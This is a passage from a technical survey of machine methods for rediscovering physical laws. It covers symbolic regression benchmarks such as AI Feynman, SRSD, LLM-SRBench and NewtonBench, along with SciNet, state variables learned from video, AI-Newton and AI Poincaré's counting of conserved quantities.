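*Science* rejected the comment. Hillar and Sommer had written an earlier version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), and its entry in a genetic programming bibliography points to a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year. *Science* did print a more general objection, a letter from the physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams. Communications of the ACM reports that they doubted computers could go beyond routine research and produce a scientific revolution.

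Schmidt and Lipson's 2010 chapter gives only the simple ratio of partial derivatives, without the terms that cause the cancellation. It also reports new tests in which the search found the correct equation in all 20 runs on each of six data sets. One of the six was a simulated spring pendulum, a weight that swings while its spring stretches, whose kinetic energy also depends on its position. The search could not have succeeded in every run if the score were flat.

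The recovered energy formulas remain valid, but the published account of how the program found them does not. The claim about Lagrangians is weaker. Hills, Grütter and Hudson (2015), in *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data*, note that the 2010 chapter omits that claim.

Hills and colleagues instead built prior knowledge openly into their score, using the principle of least action. The equations of motion follow from this principle once the Lagrangian is known. Hillar and Sommer had proposed a score of this type. On simulated data for a single pendulum with angular velocity $\dot\theta$, the search returned $0.25\,\dot\theta^2 + 2.0\cos\theta$, which is the textbook Lagrangian up to an overall factor. For the double pendulum, a version limited to polynomials predicted the motion it had trained on but did poorly from other starting points. The version that could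 use sines and cosines produced no result with the computing power they had.

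## Benchmarks built from textbook equations

Schaffer scored BACON on a hundred cases from the *Physical Review*, but the test problems that became standard came much later. Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, physicists at MIT, published them with their program *AI Feynman*. They took 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, Richard Feynman's three-volume course, and generated a table of data from each. A program's score is the share of the equations it recovers.

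Udrescu and Tegmark, unlike Schaffer, know the right formula for certain because they computed the data from it. Each table has 100,000 rows. They drew every input at random between 1 and 5, and changed the range slightly where it would have led to dividing by zero or taking the root of a negative number. They added no measurement error to the output. The program being tested may also use the variables' units. Its answer counts as correct if subtracting the true formula from it and simplifying gives zero.

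### How AI Feynman works

Trying all formulas in order of length is practical only for short ones. Udrescu and Tegmark estimate that this search would take 100 times the age of the universe for one equation in a harder set. Their program therefore tries to simplify each problem before searching.

It begins with dimensional analysis, which combines the variables into ratios without units. It then tries polynomials up to the fourth degree and a brute-force search through short formulas. If both fail, it trains a neural network on the table. The network serves as a stand-in for the unknown function $f$, because the program can evaluate it at points the table doesn't contain. This makes two kinds of test possible:

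- **Symmetry.** The program adds the same amount to $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the output stays the same, only their difference matters, and one variable replaces two. Similar tests cover sums, products and ratios.
- **Separability.** The program varies $x_1$ with $x_2$ held fixed, then $x_2$ with $x_1$ held fixed, and checks whether the two results multiplied together give $f$ up to a constant factor. If so, $f$ is a product of two parts with no variable in common, and the program can solve each part alone.

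After each success, the program starts again on the smaller problem. This is an indirect form of law extraction, because the formula comes from properties of the trained network and not from its weights.

Newton's law of gravitation shows the whole sequence. The table gives the force, $G$, two masses and six coordinates, nine inputs in all. Dimensional analysis leaves six ratios. The network reveals two symmetries, so that the $y$ and $z$ coordinates enter only through their differences, and four variables remain. It also shows that the mass ratio separates from the rest. The problem is now

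$$\frac{F}{G m_1^2/x_1^2} = \frac{a}{(b-1)^2 + g^2 + h^2},$$

where $a = m_2/m_1$, $b = x_2/x_1$, and $g$ and $h$ are the differences in $y$ and $z$ divided by $x_1$. The numerator is a polynomial, and so is the other factor once the program turns it upside down. The run took about 100 minutes. It needed a million data points, and it tolerated noise of only one part in 100,000.

### What the units settle

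Kepler's third law, which BACON found by multiplying and dividing columns, is also in Udrescu and Tegmark's collection. The period $t$ depends on the size of the orbit $d$, on $G$ and on the two masses. Suppose that

$$t = G^{\alpha}\, m_1^{\beta}\, d^{\gamma} \times (\text{some function of } m_2/m_1).$$

The units of $G$ are m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², and the right side has to come out in seconds. Matching seconds gives $-2\alpha = 1$, so $\alpha = -\tfrac12$. Matching kilograms gives $\beta = \alpha = -\tfrac12$. Matching metres gives $3\alpha + \gamma = 0$, so $\gamma = \tfrac32$. Therefore

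$$t = \sqrt{\frac{d^3}{G m_1}} \times (\text{some function of } m_2/m_1).$$

A planet is so much lighter than the sun that the mass ratio $m_2/m_1$ is practically zero, which makes the unknown function of that ratio effectively constant. The relation $t^2 \propto d^3$ therefore follows without any data. The data table is needed only to find the function itself, $2\pi/\sqrt{1 + m_2/m_1}$.

The units of $G$ follow from gravity's inverse-square law. If the force fell off with the cube of the distance, $G$ would need units of m⁴ kg⁻¹ s⁻², and the same calculation would give $t \propto d^2$. Supplying the units of $G$ therefore clearly leaks the exponent.

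According to the results table in *AI Feynman*, dimensional analysis alone solved 26 of the 100 equations, up to a constant factor. Eureqa also solved all 26. The units leak information about the answers, but the program still solved 93 equations without them, because its neural network tests could remove the same variables, though more slowly.

### The score against Eureqa

Udrescu and Tegmark allowed two hours of computing per equation. Eureqa recovered 71 of the 100 and AI Feynman all of them. (The paper's conclusion gives 68 for Eureqa, but the table adds up to 71.)

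AI Feynman's perfect score on these 100 equations should count for less because Udrescu and Tegmark improved the program while testing it on them. They acknowledge this and call the 100 a training set. Better evidence comes from 20 harder equations that they chose after fixing the program's settings. AI Feynman solved 18 of these and Eureqa solved three. Eureqa missed Kepler's third law, although this version of the law has four inputs and BACON's had two.

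AI Feynman also has an inductive bias that suits textbook equations. On another published collection, where most formulas are arbitrary combinations of functions, it recovered 66.7 percent and Eureqa recovered 48.9 percent. Udrescu and Tegmark attribute AI Feynman's lower score on this collection than on textbook equations to the formulas' lack of symmetries and separable parts. It is not known whether an undiscovered law of nature would resemble textbook equations in this respect.

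AI Feynman depends heavily on clean data. In *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023) report that it recovered 40 laws in a test on 81 of the 100, with ten slightly noisy observations of each. The original program had a successor by then. In *AI Feynman 2.0*, Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) describe the successor as typically orders of magnitude more robust to noise and bad data.

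### SRBench and SRSD

Two later benchmarks reuse the Feynman equations, and *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats these two as the field's main earlier benchmarks. One is SRBench, which William La Cava and colleagues released in 2021. It adds a group of dynamical systems to the Feynman equations and runs many symbolic regression programs under the same conditions.

SRBench counts a non-constant formula as an exact solution if it differs from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor. ERBench uses the same rule, which is more lenient than the one in *AI Feynman*.

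La Cava and colleagues also repeated the recovery tests with noise added to the output, up to a tenth of the output's typical size. This is a severe test for programs developed on noise-free data. Udrescu and Tegmark had increased the noise tenfold at a time until their program failed, and they reported that it recovered almost half of the 100 equations with noise at a hundredth of the output's typical size, but none at a tenth.

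SRSD, a 2022 benchmark by Yoshitomo Matsubara and colleagues, makes three corrections to the AI Feynman data. The most important is that it samples each variable from a physically plausible range. According to Cory-Wright and colleagues, Matsubara and colleagues object that AI Feynman's data lie far from anything observable. AI Feynman's tables treat the gravitational constant $G$ as a variable with values from 1 to 5, though no physicist can vary it. The range also affects whether a program can recover an equation. In the formula for relativistic mass, $m_0/\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}$, the square root visibly changes the result when $v$ is a sizeable fraction of $c$. For an aircraft at 300 metres per second, it changes the mass by about five parts in $10^{13}$, which is too little for any program to find in realistic measurements.

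Matsubara and colleagues also made a second version of every table with irrelevant variables added, so that a program has to work out which columns matter. This only partly addresses Chalmers and colleagues' complaint about BACON, because the right columns are still in the table, already measured and labelled.

The third repair is a graded score. Exact recovery gives a formula with one wrong sign the same score as an unrelated formula. SRSD instead writes both formulas as trees of operations and variables and counts how many nodes one must insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other. It divides this count by the number of nodes in the true tree and caps the resulting distance at 1. If the true formula has nine nodes and the answer needs three changes, the distance is one third. The measure is useful for comparing failures, but a small distance can still mean different physics,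 since changing a single minus to a plus can turn attraction into repulsion.

### Solvers that have read the textbook

None of these repairs helps when the solver has already learned the equation. BACON, Eureqa and AI Feynman start from numerical data, but a language model was probably trained on the *Feynman Lectures* or hundreds of texts that repeat their formulas. If a prompt describes the inputs as two masses and a distance and the output as a force, the model can write down Newton's law of gravitation without using the data.

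Shojaee and colleagues found indirect evidence that language models may recall the equations instead of working them out from data. They had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, propose formulas for the Feynman problems over many rounds. The error dropped sharply within the first few rounds, as one would expect from recall, whereas a search guided by data should improve gradually.

Their benchmark, LLM-SRBench, has 239 problems of two types. The 111 problems in the first group rearrange Feynman equations into unfamiliar forms. For example, the stored energy of an oscillator is

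$$E = \tfrac14 m x^2(\omega^2 + \omega_0^2),$$

and the new task is to find the mass from the energy:

$$m = \frac{4E}{x^2(\omega^2+\omega_0^2)}.$$

Shojaee and colleagues discarded any problem that a language model could solve without data. The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. For example, one describes a chemical reaction using two ordinary decay terms and a term not found in textbooks, the sine of the concentration.

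The best systems in 2025 solved 31.5 percent of the first group and 28.1 percent of the second, with a language model judging whether the formulas matched. The first score is low partly by design, because the filter removed problems that models could solve from memory alone.

The rearranged problems don't rule out recall entirely. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) point out in *NewtonBench* that a model may remember the original law and solve it for the new variable, which is easy algebra. They consider the invented-term problems safe from memorisation but too far removed from real physics.

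### NewtonBench

Zheng and colleagues alter 12 real laws, including gravitation, Coulomb's law and Snell's law of refraction, by changing an operation or an exponent. For example, an inverse square might become an inverse cube. The units of the constant change to keep the equation consistent, as with $G$ above. This gives 108 altered laws in three grades of difficulty.

The model also has to collect its own data. It chooses the inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and a simulator returns the result. In the simplest setting, this result is the output of the hidden law. In the harder settings, the law is one part of a larger system, so the model may get only a body's motion and have to infer the force from it, using other equations given in the prompt. Each law is tested in three settings, which makes 324 tasks in total.

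A language model checks whether the submitted law has the right form, ignoring the values of constants. Its assessments matched those of human experts in 98.3 percent of cases.

The table gives the percentage of laws recovered. The first two rows are from Zheng and colleagues' test of 11 models in October 2025. The others are from *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, which Yu, Feng and colleagues published in late November 2026. EpiCompass, their own add-on, records each hypothesis with the evidence for and against it, and has the model review that record before it answers.

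| Model | Law alone, easy | Law alone, hard | Complex system, easy | Complex system, hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.4 | 83.3 | 68.8 | 29.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 13.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.7 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 7.4 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, EpiCompass | 90.7 | 50.9 | 57.4 | 17.6 | 53.0 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.4 | 56.9 | 76.4 | 12.5 | 66.5 |
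| Muse-Glimmer-30B, EpiCompass | 94.4 | 70.8 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 72.1 |

Yu and colleagues tested smaller and faster models, not the strongest ones of late 2026, and used their own test procedure, so their results don't show that progress stopped after GPT-5. Their figures do indicate that a good method for handling evidence can raise a model's score by 15 percentage points. They also found that a quarter of the runs by another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, contained claims its own data didn't support. In about a sixth, the model identified conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis.

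When Zheng and colleagues added noise at a level of 0.0001 to the results GPT-5-mini received, its accuracy fell by 13 to 15 percent. Access to a programming tool helped the weak models but slightly harmed the strong ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 72.9 to 69.6 percent. They suspect that strong models use the tool to fit the first plausible formula and then stop exploring, though they note that their evidence is only a correlation.

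Recalling the finished formula doesn't help a solver on NewtonBench, but a lot of other prior knowledge does. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that the solver knows the relevant variables from the start. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) objects more broadly that recent interactive tests mostly take well-known laws and shift their parameters. Its own simulated worlds include hidden particle types and extra dimensions, and the solver sees only noisy particle tracks.

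Yu and colleagues ran the same models on both benchmarks. Muse-Glimmer-30B, without the add-on, recovered 66.5 percent of the laws in NewtonBench but passed in none of the worlds in DiscoverPhysics, even with three attempts at each. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the weakest of the three on NewtonBench, was the best on DiscoverPhysics, passing in 18.2 percent of the worlds within three attempts. The two benchmarks define success differently, so the percentages aren't comparable. That difference less easily explains the reversed order, which suggests that skill at finding an altered textbook law doesn't carry over to stranger physics.

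### Worlds where F = mv

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, also removes the familiar vocabulary. The models must infer the rules of each world from ten to twelve observations in everyday language. In one world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, so $F = mv$. A block moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops when the pull ends. Another world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because it belongs above. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1 percent per second.

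Each trial has four stages. The model infers rules, restates them so that others could apply them, predicts new situations, and reviews its own work for mistakes. Each stage runs in a fresh session that receives only the final text of earlier stages. The models may not use words such as "acceleration" or "inertia", even to deny that they apply. Zhang fixed the pass criteria in advance and ran five trials per world with each of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

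A trial passes only if it passes the first three stages. In the first two worlds, the rules must also form a compact, well-organised set.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 6/15 |
| Aristotle | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 6/15 |
| Decay World | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/15 |

The models were better at finding laws than the totals suggest. In the $F = mv$ world, Claude and GPT inferred correct rules in all ten of their trials. GPT's three failures were due only to repetitive or poorly organised rule sets. Gemini's failures were more serious, because in four of five trials it inferred $F = ma$ even though the observations contradicted it.

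In Decay World, the models got the direction of change right in all 60 numerical predictions but the size wrong in 23. The most common mistake was to assume that energy was what decayed and calculate the rest from that. For example, suppose a spring's swing starts at 10 centimetres. If the swing loses 1 percent per second, it measures 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds, as the observations state. If the energy loses 1 percent per second, the swing shrinks only half as fast, because energy is proportional to the square of the swing, and about 6 centimetres remain. The models thus used real physics in their calculations even when they had stated the new rule correctly, a habit that would have raised their score in a test on real laws.

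Judging prose was much harder than comparing formulas. Two language models, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, judged every answer. Using two judges revealed frequent disagreements in all three worlds, which a human had to settle. The human agreed with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputed cases in Aristotle's world, and with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 in the $F = mv$ world. In Decay World, the GPT judge sometimes cited forbidden words that the answer didn't contain.

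Five trials per model are too few to rank the models, as Zhang acknowledges, and the findings apply only to the three models tested. The models reviewed their own work poorly throughout. Among trials with a mistake in the first three stages, the model reported no mistake in 5 of 6, 7 of 9 and 10 of 15.

### Models trained on tables

A model could also have been exposed to the Feynman equations through data other than text. Tabular foundation models are networks trained on a huge number of tables to fill in missing entries, which they can then do for a new table without further training. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on fresh data from 316 equations in the Feynman set and LLM-SRBench. These models return predictions but no formula, so the test concerns only the weakest kind of rediscovery.

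Unlike most developers of language models, the developers of these models list their training data, so Tenachi and colleagues could check for contamination. Two of the four models were trained on real tables, one on 122 data sets and the other on 43, and neither list contains a Feynman equation. Because a table might be listed under another name, they also compared how well each model ranked on data it was trained on and on similar data it wasn't. They found no advantage from having trained on the data, though their method would miss an effect smaller than about one place in the ranking.

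Within the range of the data, the tabular models predicted better than the six conventional methods. They showed no sign of using units. If they did, their errors should depend on how many unitless ratios a problem reduces to, as in the Kepler's law example, but the errors varied with the number of columns instead. One model, TabPFN-3, had its largest lead on 26 problems where units determine the formula up to a constant. These formulas are all simple products of powers, however, and Tenachi and colleagues think that simplicity is the likelier reason for the lead.

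The predictions broke down outside the range of the data. Tenachi and colleagues gave the four models 200 noiseless points from a damped oscillator and used them to extrapolate the curve. All four reproduced the oscillation where they had data, but their predictions flattened into a constant within about half a period after the data ended.

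## Recovering variables and concepts as well as laws

BACON and Eureqa received their variables from people, and so do the language models tested on NewtonBench. Some later systems start from rawer data and are meant to find the variables too, which makes their results harder to judge. Researchers can compare a formula with the textbook, but when a network returns an unlabelled number, they have to work out what the number measures.

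### SciNet and the angles around the sun

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built a network called SciNet, which has two halves. The encoder compresses a set of observations into a few numbers, held by "latent" neurons. The decoder takes those numbers and a question, and outputs an answer. It never receives the observations, so everything it needs from them has to pass through the bottleneck of latent neurons. For a particle moving at constant speed, the observations might be its positions over the first few seconds, and the question might be where it will be at a later time. Two latent numbers are enough for this, for instance the starting position and the speed.

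The question largely determines what the network has to store. In one test, a free particle hits a ball on a rotating rod. The observations cover the motion before the collision, and the question contains a later time and the free particle's path after the collision. SciNet has to predict where the ball on the rod will be. With all masses and the rod's length set to 1, the rod's new angular velocity is

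$$\omega' = J + v',$$

where $J$ is the total angular momentum, which the collision conserves, and $v'$ is one component of the free particle's new velocity. The question already supplies $v'$, so the only missing number is $J$. SciNet had a single latent neuron for this test, and Iten and colleagues found that it stored $J$. With that question and one neuron, it could hardly have predicted well by storing anything else.

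The best-known test is named after Copernicus. SciNet received the directions of the sun and Mars as seen from the earth, and had to predict both for each of the next 20 weeks (50 later in training). Iten and colleagues simulated 3,665 weekly observations covering Copernicus' lifetime, with the earth and Mars moving at constant speed on circular orbits. They gave the network two latent neurons and allowed each latent number to change from week to week only by a fixed amount, which the network learned:

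$$r(t+1) = r(t) + b.$$

The typical error was below 0.4 percent of a full circle, or about 1.4 degrees. Iten and colleagues then plotted the two latent numbers against $\varphi_E$ and $\varphi_M$, the angles of the earth and Mars as seen from the sun. Each latent number was a linear combination of these angles.

The update rule explains much of this result. On circular orbits, $\varphi_E$ and $\varphi_M$ each grow by a constant amount every week, and so does any weighted sum of them. The direction of Mars from the earth does not, because Mars seems to move backwards whenever the earth overtakes it, so the rule excludes that direction as a latent number. Iten and colleagues say openly that they imposed the rule. For systems where no such simple rule works, they suggest trying more complex rules in turn until the predictions are good.

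The inputs also contained half of the answer. The direction from the earth to the sun is exactly opposite to the direction from the sun to the earth, so one of the two inputs was $\varphi_E$ plus half a turn, and the network only had to find the angle of Mars.

Krenn, in *Physics Insights from Neural Networks*, calls it impressive that SciNet switched to a heliocentric view without explicit instructions. Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis, in Nautilus' *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (2019), object that the network only extracted two numbers, which people identified as angles around the sun. They write that nothing in the network ruled out the numbers being angles around two different centres.

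The geometry supports Marcus and Davis. If the orbits have radii $R_E$ and $R_M$, the position of Mars relative to the earth is

$$R_M(\cos\varphi_M, \sin\varphi_M) - R_E(\cos\varphi_E, \sin\varphi_E).$$

SciNet's latent numbers fit a sun-centred and an earth-centred system equally well, so the word "heliocentric" comes from the people who read the plot. Copernicus would read the numbers as two planets circling the sun. The same two angles also fit the simplest form of Ptolemy's earth-centred scheme, in which a small circle is carried around on a large one. In that scheme, one starts at the earth, goes a distance $R_M$ in the direction $\varphi_M$ to an empty point, and from there goes a distance $R_E$ in the direction in which the sun appears from the earth.

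Marcus and Davis also point out that the simulated sky was much simpler than the real one. The orbit of Mars is tilted by 1.8 degrees, so the planet also moves north and south within a strip about 4 degrees wide. Ptolemy's measurements were mostly accurate to about a tenth of a degree, so Copernicus had to account for this motion, which the simulation leaves out.

Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, repeated the test without the fixed-step rule. They used a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation), in which a small network learns how fast the latent numbers $h$ change, as a function $dh/dt = f(h)$. They also trained models with one to four latent neurons, rather than fixing the number in advance, and kept the smallest number that didn't make the error much worse. This gave two latent numbers, which were again linear combinations of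 the angles around the sun, changing at constant rates.

This is better evidence than SciNet's result because the network had a real alternative. The earth lies inside the orbit of Mars, so each direction in which Mars can appear corresponds to a single point on that orbit. The network could therefore have kept the two input angles as its latent numbers and learned a more complicated $f$. Training produced the simpler description without a rule that required it. (The design may still have helped, since the network for $f$ was smaller than the encoder and decoder.)

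### Counting the variables in a video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), including Eureqa co-developer Hod Lipson, start from video in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*. A colour frame of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, while a swinging pendulum has only two state variables, its angle and angular velocity. A single frame doesn't show velocity, so the network receives two consecutive frames and predicts the next two.

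Its bottleneck holds 64 or 8,192 numbers, far more than the system needs. Chen and colleagues tried shrinking the bottleneck directly, but the predictions broke down before it reached the right size. Instead they estimated the number of variables from the geometry of the latent numbers. Each pair of frames gives one point in the latent space. If the system has $d$ state variables, the points lie on a $d$-dimensional surface, and the number of neighbours within a small distance $r$ of a point grows like $r^d$. Doubling the distance gives four times as many neighbours on a two-dimensional surface and sixteen times as many on a four-dimensional one. The Levina–Bickel method turns this into an estimate for each point,

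$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-2}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1},$$

where $T_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour and $k$ is the number of neighbours used. The method then combines the estimates from all the points.

The table adds results for three systems without a known answer, which Columbia Engineering (2022) reported when the study appeared in a journal.

| Filmed system | Known number of variables | Rounded estimate |
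|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 |
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 4 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 6 |
| Air dancer (an inflatable tube figure) | unknown | 8 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 8 |
| Flames | unknown | 24 |

The perfect score on the known systems depends partly on the rounding. Chen and colleagues rounded each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. According to Columbia Engineering, the raw estimate for the double pendulum was 4.7, which rounds to the correct value of 4 under this rule but to 5 if rounded to the nearest whole number. The count therefore relied on prior knowledge of mechanics. The rule is also harder to justify for flames, since a temperature has no velocity to pair with. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), which presents a later method of this kind, rounds to the nearest whole number instead.

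Once they had the count, Chen and colleagues trained a second network to compress the latent numbers into that many variables. Columbia Engineering reports that two of the four variables for the double pendulum loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. When they restarted the program, it returned the same number of variables but different ones each time.

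Lipson suggests that physicists might be describing some phenomena with the wrong variables. A more ordinary explanation for the changing results is that many sets of variables achieve the accurate frames and accurate compression that training rewards, so the random starting weights can determine which set the network finds. Chen and colleagues say that a pendulum's state variables aren't unique. Their example, kinetic and potential energy, doesn't quite work, because both have the same values on the left and right of the swing. Wetzel and colleagues warn in their review that it is often unclear whether a model's latent variables carry information about the source of the data or are artefacts.

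### AI-Newton's written concepts

Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Newton*, avoid unlabelled numbers by writing every concept as an explicit definition. A neural network helps to select which concepts to try, but it doesn't store them. The program keeps its results in three layers:

- Symbols are the names and mathematical operations that may appear in a formula.
- Concepts are definitions built from those symbols. Velocity, for example, is the rate of change of a ball's coordinate. Mass is how far a standard spring stretches when the ball hangs from it.
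- Laws are statements that some expression is zero or stays constant, either in one experiment or across many.

In each trial, the program takes one experiment and a few concepts and searches for a simple relation between them. If a general law fails in the new experiment, the program tries to repair it by adding a term. For instance, kinetic energy is conserved when balls collide elastically but not when a spring is attached. Adding a term for the spring's stored energy restores the law. The program then discards laws that follow from simpler ones and turns any new conserved quantity into a concept for later use.

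Fang and colleagues tested the system on 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs, inclined planes and orbiting bodies, and added random measurement errors. In up to 1,200 trials, it found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average. The laws included Newton's second law, the law of gravitation and the conservation of energy and momentum, though some formulas differed from the textbook convention by a factor of 2. Removing some experiments at random didn't prevent the main discoveries, but it changed how long they took.

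The program also found mass in another way, from how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. It detected that this "inertial" mass equals the "gravitational" mass measured by hanging the ball, and kept only one. This equality is an important experimental finding in nature, but it holds in a simulation of Newtonian mechanics because the programmer uses the same number $m$ for both.

The system starts without mass, energy or force, but its designers supplied a good deal that suits mechanics, despite the phrase "without Prior Physical Knowledge" in the paper's title. They divided the world into balls, springs, planes and clocks, and specified that one measures a ball's position and a spring's length. They also provided templates for concepts, including a fixed property of an object (which matches mass), a sum over all objects of one type (total energy) and a universal constant (the gravitational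 constant). The rule that conserved quantities become concepts also steers the search towards energy and momentum.

The most specific choice is the gradient, which measures how a quantity changes with position. The program's version of Newton's second law for a ball attached to a spring near the ground is

$$m\,a + \nabla V_k + \nabla V_g = 0,$$

where $V_k$ and $V_g$ are the energies stored in the spring and in the ball's height. The force is minus the gradient of the stored energy, so a program that has the operator $\nabla$ can reach forces in one step from energies. On a slope, the ordinary gradient depends on how one writes the height. Fang and colleagues therefore defined a version that gives just the part of the force along the slope, and they say that it helps the program find the laws of motion there.

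### Deciding what a variable is

Good predictions cannot show which variables a network uses. Suppose the textbook variables form a list $z$ that changes according to $dz/dt = F(z)$. Now mix them into a new list $h = Az$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. Then

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = A\,F(A^{-1}h),$$

so $h$ follows a law of its own and predicts exactly as well as $z$. Each study therefore needed a separate check.

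Iten and colleagues and Li and colleagues looked for linear relations between the latent numbers and the textbook quantities. Across four tests, Li and colleagues report average errors of 1 to 3 percent for the variables and 1 to 10 percent for their rates of change. In the gravity test, the network was given a body's starting distance from a much heavier body and had to predict the distance $r$ at 100 later moments. The two latent numbers were close to linear combinations of $r$ and $dr/dt$. The network returned no formula for the force, so Li and colleagues inserted the known formula and checked that the learned rates of change agreed with it. The linear fit is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because the simulated runs differed only in their starting distance. At any one moment the data therefore form a single curve, and a plane fits a curve more easily than scattered points.

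Chen and colleagues used a looser check. They trained a separate five-layer network to calculate the angles, velocities and energy from their variables, using correct values for 30 percent of the data. For the double pendulum, the angles were off by about 10 degrees and the angular velocities by 88 and 127 degrees per second. When they instead used the same number of variables from a linear compression of the latent numbers, the errors were much larger, at 17 to 46 degrees for the angles. Their variables therefore retain more of the pendulum's state than the linear ones do, but none of them is necessarily an angle, because a flexible network can translate one complete set of variables into any other.

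Both checks, like a linear probe, require already knowing the textbook quantities. AI-Newton's definitions are easier to check, because a physicist can read that a quantity is a spring's stretch and recognise it as a measure of mass. But someone still has to pick out the important concepts from about 90, and Fang and colleagues knew which to look for.

Untangling mixed variables takes further assumptions. SciNet's training penalises correlations between its latent numbers. In a test on a damped pendulum, Iten and colleagues varied the spring constant and the damping independently. The network stored each in its own neuron and left a third neuron unused. They note that results like this depend on uncorrelated sampling. An experimenter who doesn't yet know the relevant parameters can't easily vary them independently.

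Li and colleagues instead assumed that the hidden law is second-order, which means that it determines an acceleration. They required one latent number to be the rate of change of the other, and the network then separated $r$ from $dr/dt$. The assumption also worked for a quantum particle described by a single wave function, but not for a silver atom in a magnetic field, which has two wave functions with

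$$\psi_1'' = (V+B)\,\psi_1, \qquad \psi_2'' = (V-B)\,\psi_2,$$

where $V$ is the potential and $B$ the strength of the field. The network's four latent numbers remained mixtures of the two functions and their slopes. The reason is probably that the sum $u = \psi_1 + \psi_2$ and the difference $w = \psi_1 - \psi_2$ satisfy

$$u'' = Vu + Bw, \qquad w'' = Vw + Bu,$$

which are second-order equations too, so the assumption gives no reason to prefer the textbook pair.

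## Finding conserved quantities in trajectories

A conserved quantity is easier to check than an unlabelled latent variable because we can test whether it stays constant without knowing what it measures. The task is to find a function f of the state that is constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories. The second condition excludes trivial answers such as f = 7.

The answer is still never unique. As with Eureqa's score, any smooth function g(E) of the energy E passes as well, because

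$$\frac{d}{dt}\,g(E) = g'(E)\,\frac{dE}{dt} = 0.$$

If the energy E and the angular momentum L both stay constant, so does any combination of them, such as E + L². Arora, Bihlo and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic machine learning of conservation laws from data*, point out that this makes it hard to identify the simplest form of a set of conserved quantities and to determine how many are independent. Quantities are independent if none is a function of the others. The number of independent quantities doesn't depend on how they are written. For example, E and L count as two, and so do E + L and E − L.

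Counting conserved quantities, computing the value of one for any given state, and writing down its formula are separate tasks, and a method can succeed at one without succeeding at the others.

### Counting with AI Poincaré

Each independent conserved quantity removes one dimension from the possible motion. A frictionless pendulum has two state variables, but its constant energy confines it to a curve in the plane of angle and angular velocity. In general, if the state has N variables and the trajectory fills a surface of s dimensions, there are N − s conserved quantities.

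Liu and Tegmark (2021), in *AI Poincaré*, use a neural network to measure s from a single trajectory:

1. The program rescales the data so that they spread equally in all directions. If some weighted sum of the variables has practically no spread, it is already a conserved quantity, and the program sets it aside.
2. It adds random noise to points on the trajectory, which moves them off the surface.
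3. It trains a network to return each noisy point to its original position. The network can't tell exactly where the point came from, so the best it can do is move it straight back to the surface.
4. It perturbs one point and pulls it back thousands of times. The results scatter along the surface but hardly at all across it.
5. It measures how much of the scatter lies in each direction, using principal component analysis. A direction with less than a tenth of an equal share counts as a conserved quantity.

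For a planet moving in a plane, the state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities. The orbit is a closed ellipse, so the planet keeps returning to the same state, and its trajectory is a one-dimensional loop. That leaves 4 − 1 = 3 conserved quantities: the energy, the angular momentum and the direction of the ellipse's long axis. The third exists only because gravity follows an inverse-square law. When Liu and Tegmark changed the exponent from 2 to 2 + ε, the ellipse slowly turned, and the program detected the loss of this quantity after roughly 1/ε orbits.

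The program found the correct count for all five simulated test systems. The last column gives the number of formulas that AI Feynman then recovered from the data.

| System | State variables | Conserved quantities | Formulas recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic oscillator | 2 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Planet orbiting a fixed sun | 4 | 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 | small swings only |
| Charged particle in a magnetic mirror | 4 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
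| Three bodies in a plane | 12 | 6 | 5 of 6 |

Each count describes a single trajectory, which may have more constants than the law guarantees. When Liu and Tegmark released both arms of the double pendulum at about 65 degrees, the motion repeated itself and the count rose to three, although only the energy stays constant in every motion of a double pendulum. They reasonably present this as the discovery of an interesting periodic orbit, but it also means we can't tell from a count of three for one planet whether the force law makes all orbits close or only this orbit happens to close. Similarly, two of the six quantities for the three bodies are the coordinates of their centre of mass, which stay constant only if the bodies have no overall drift.

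### Learning a conserved quantity

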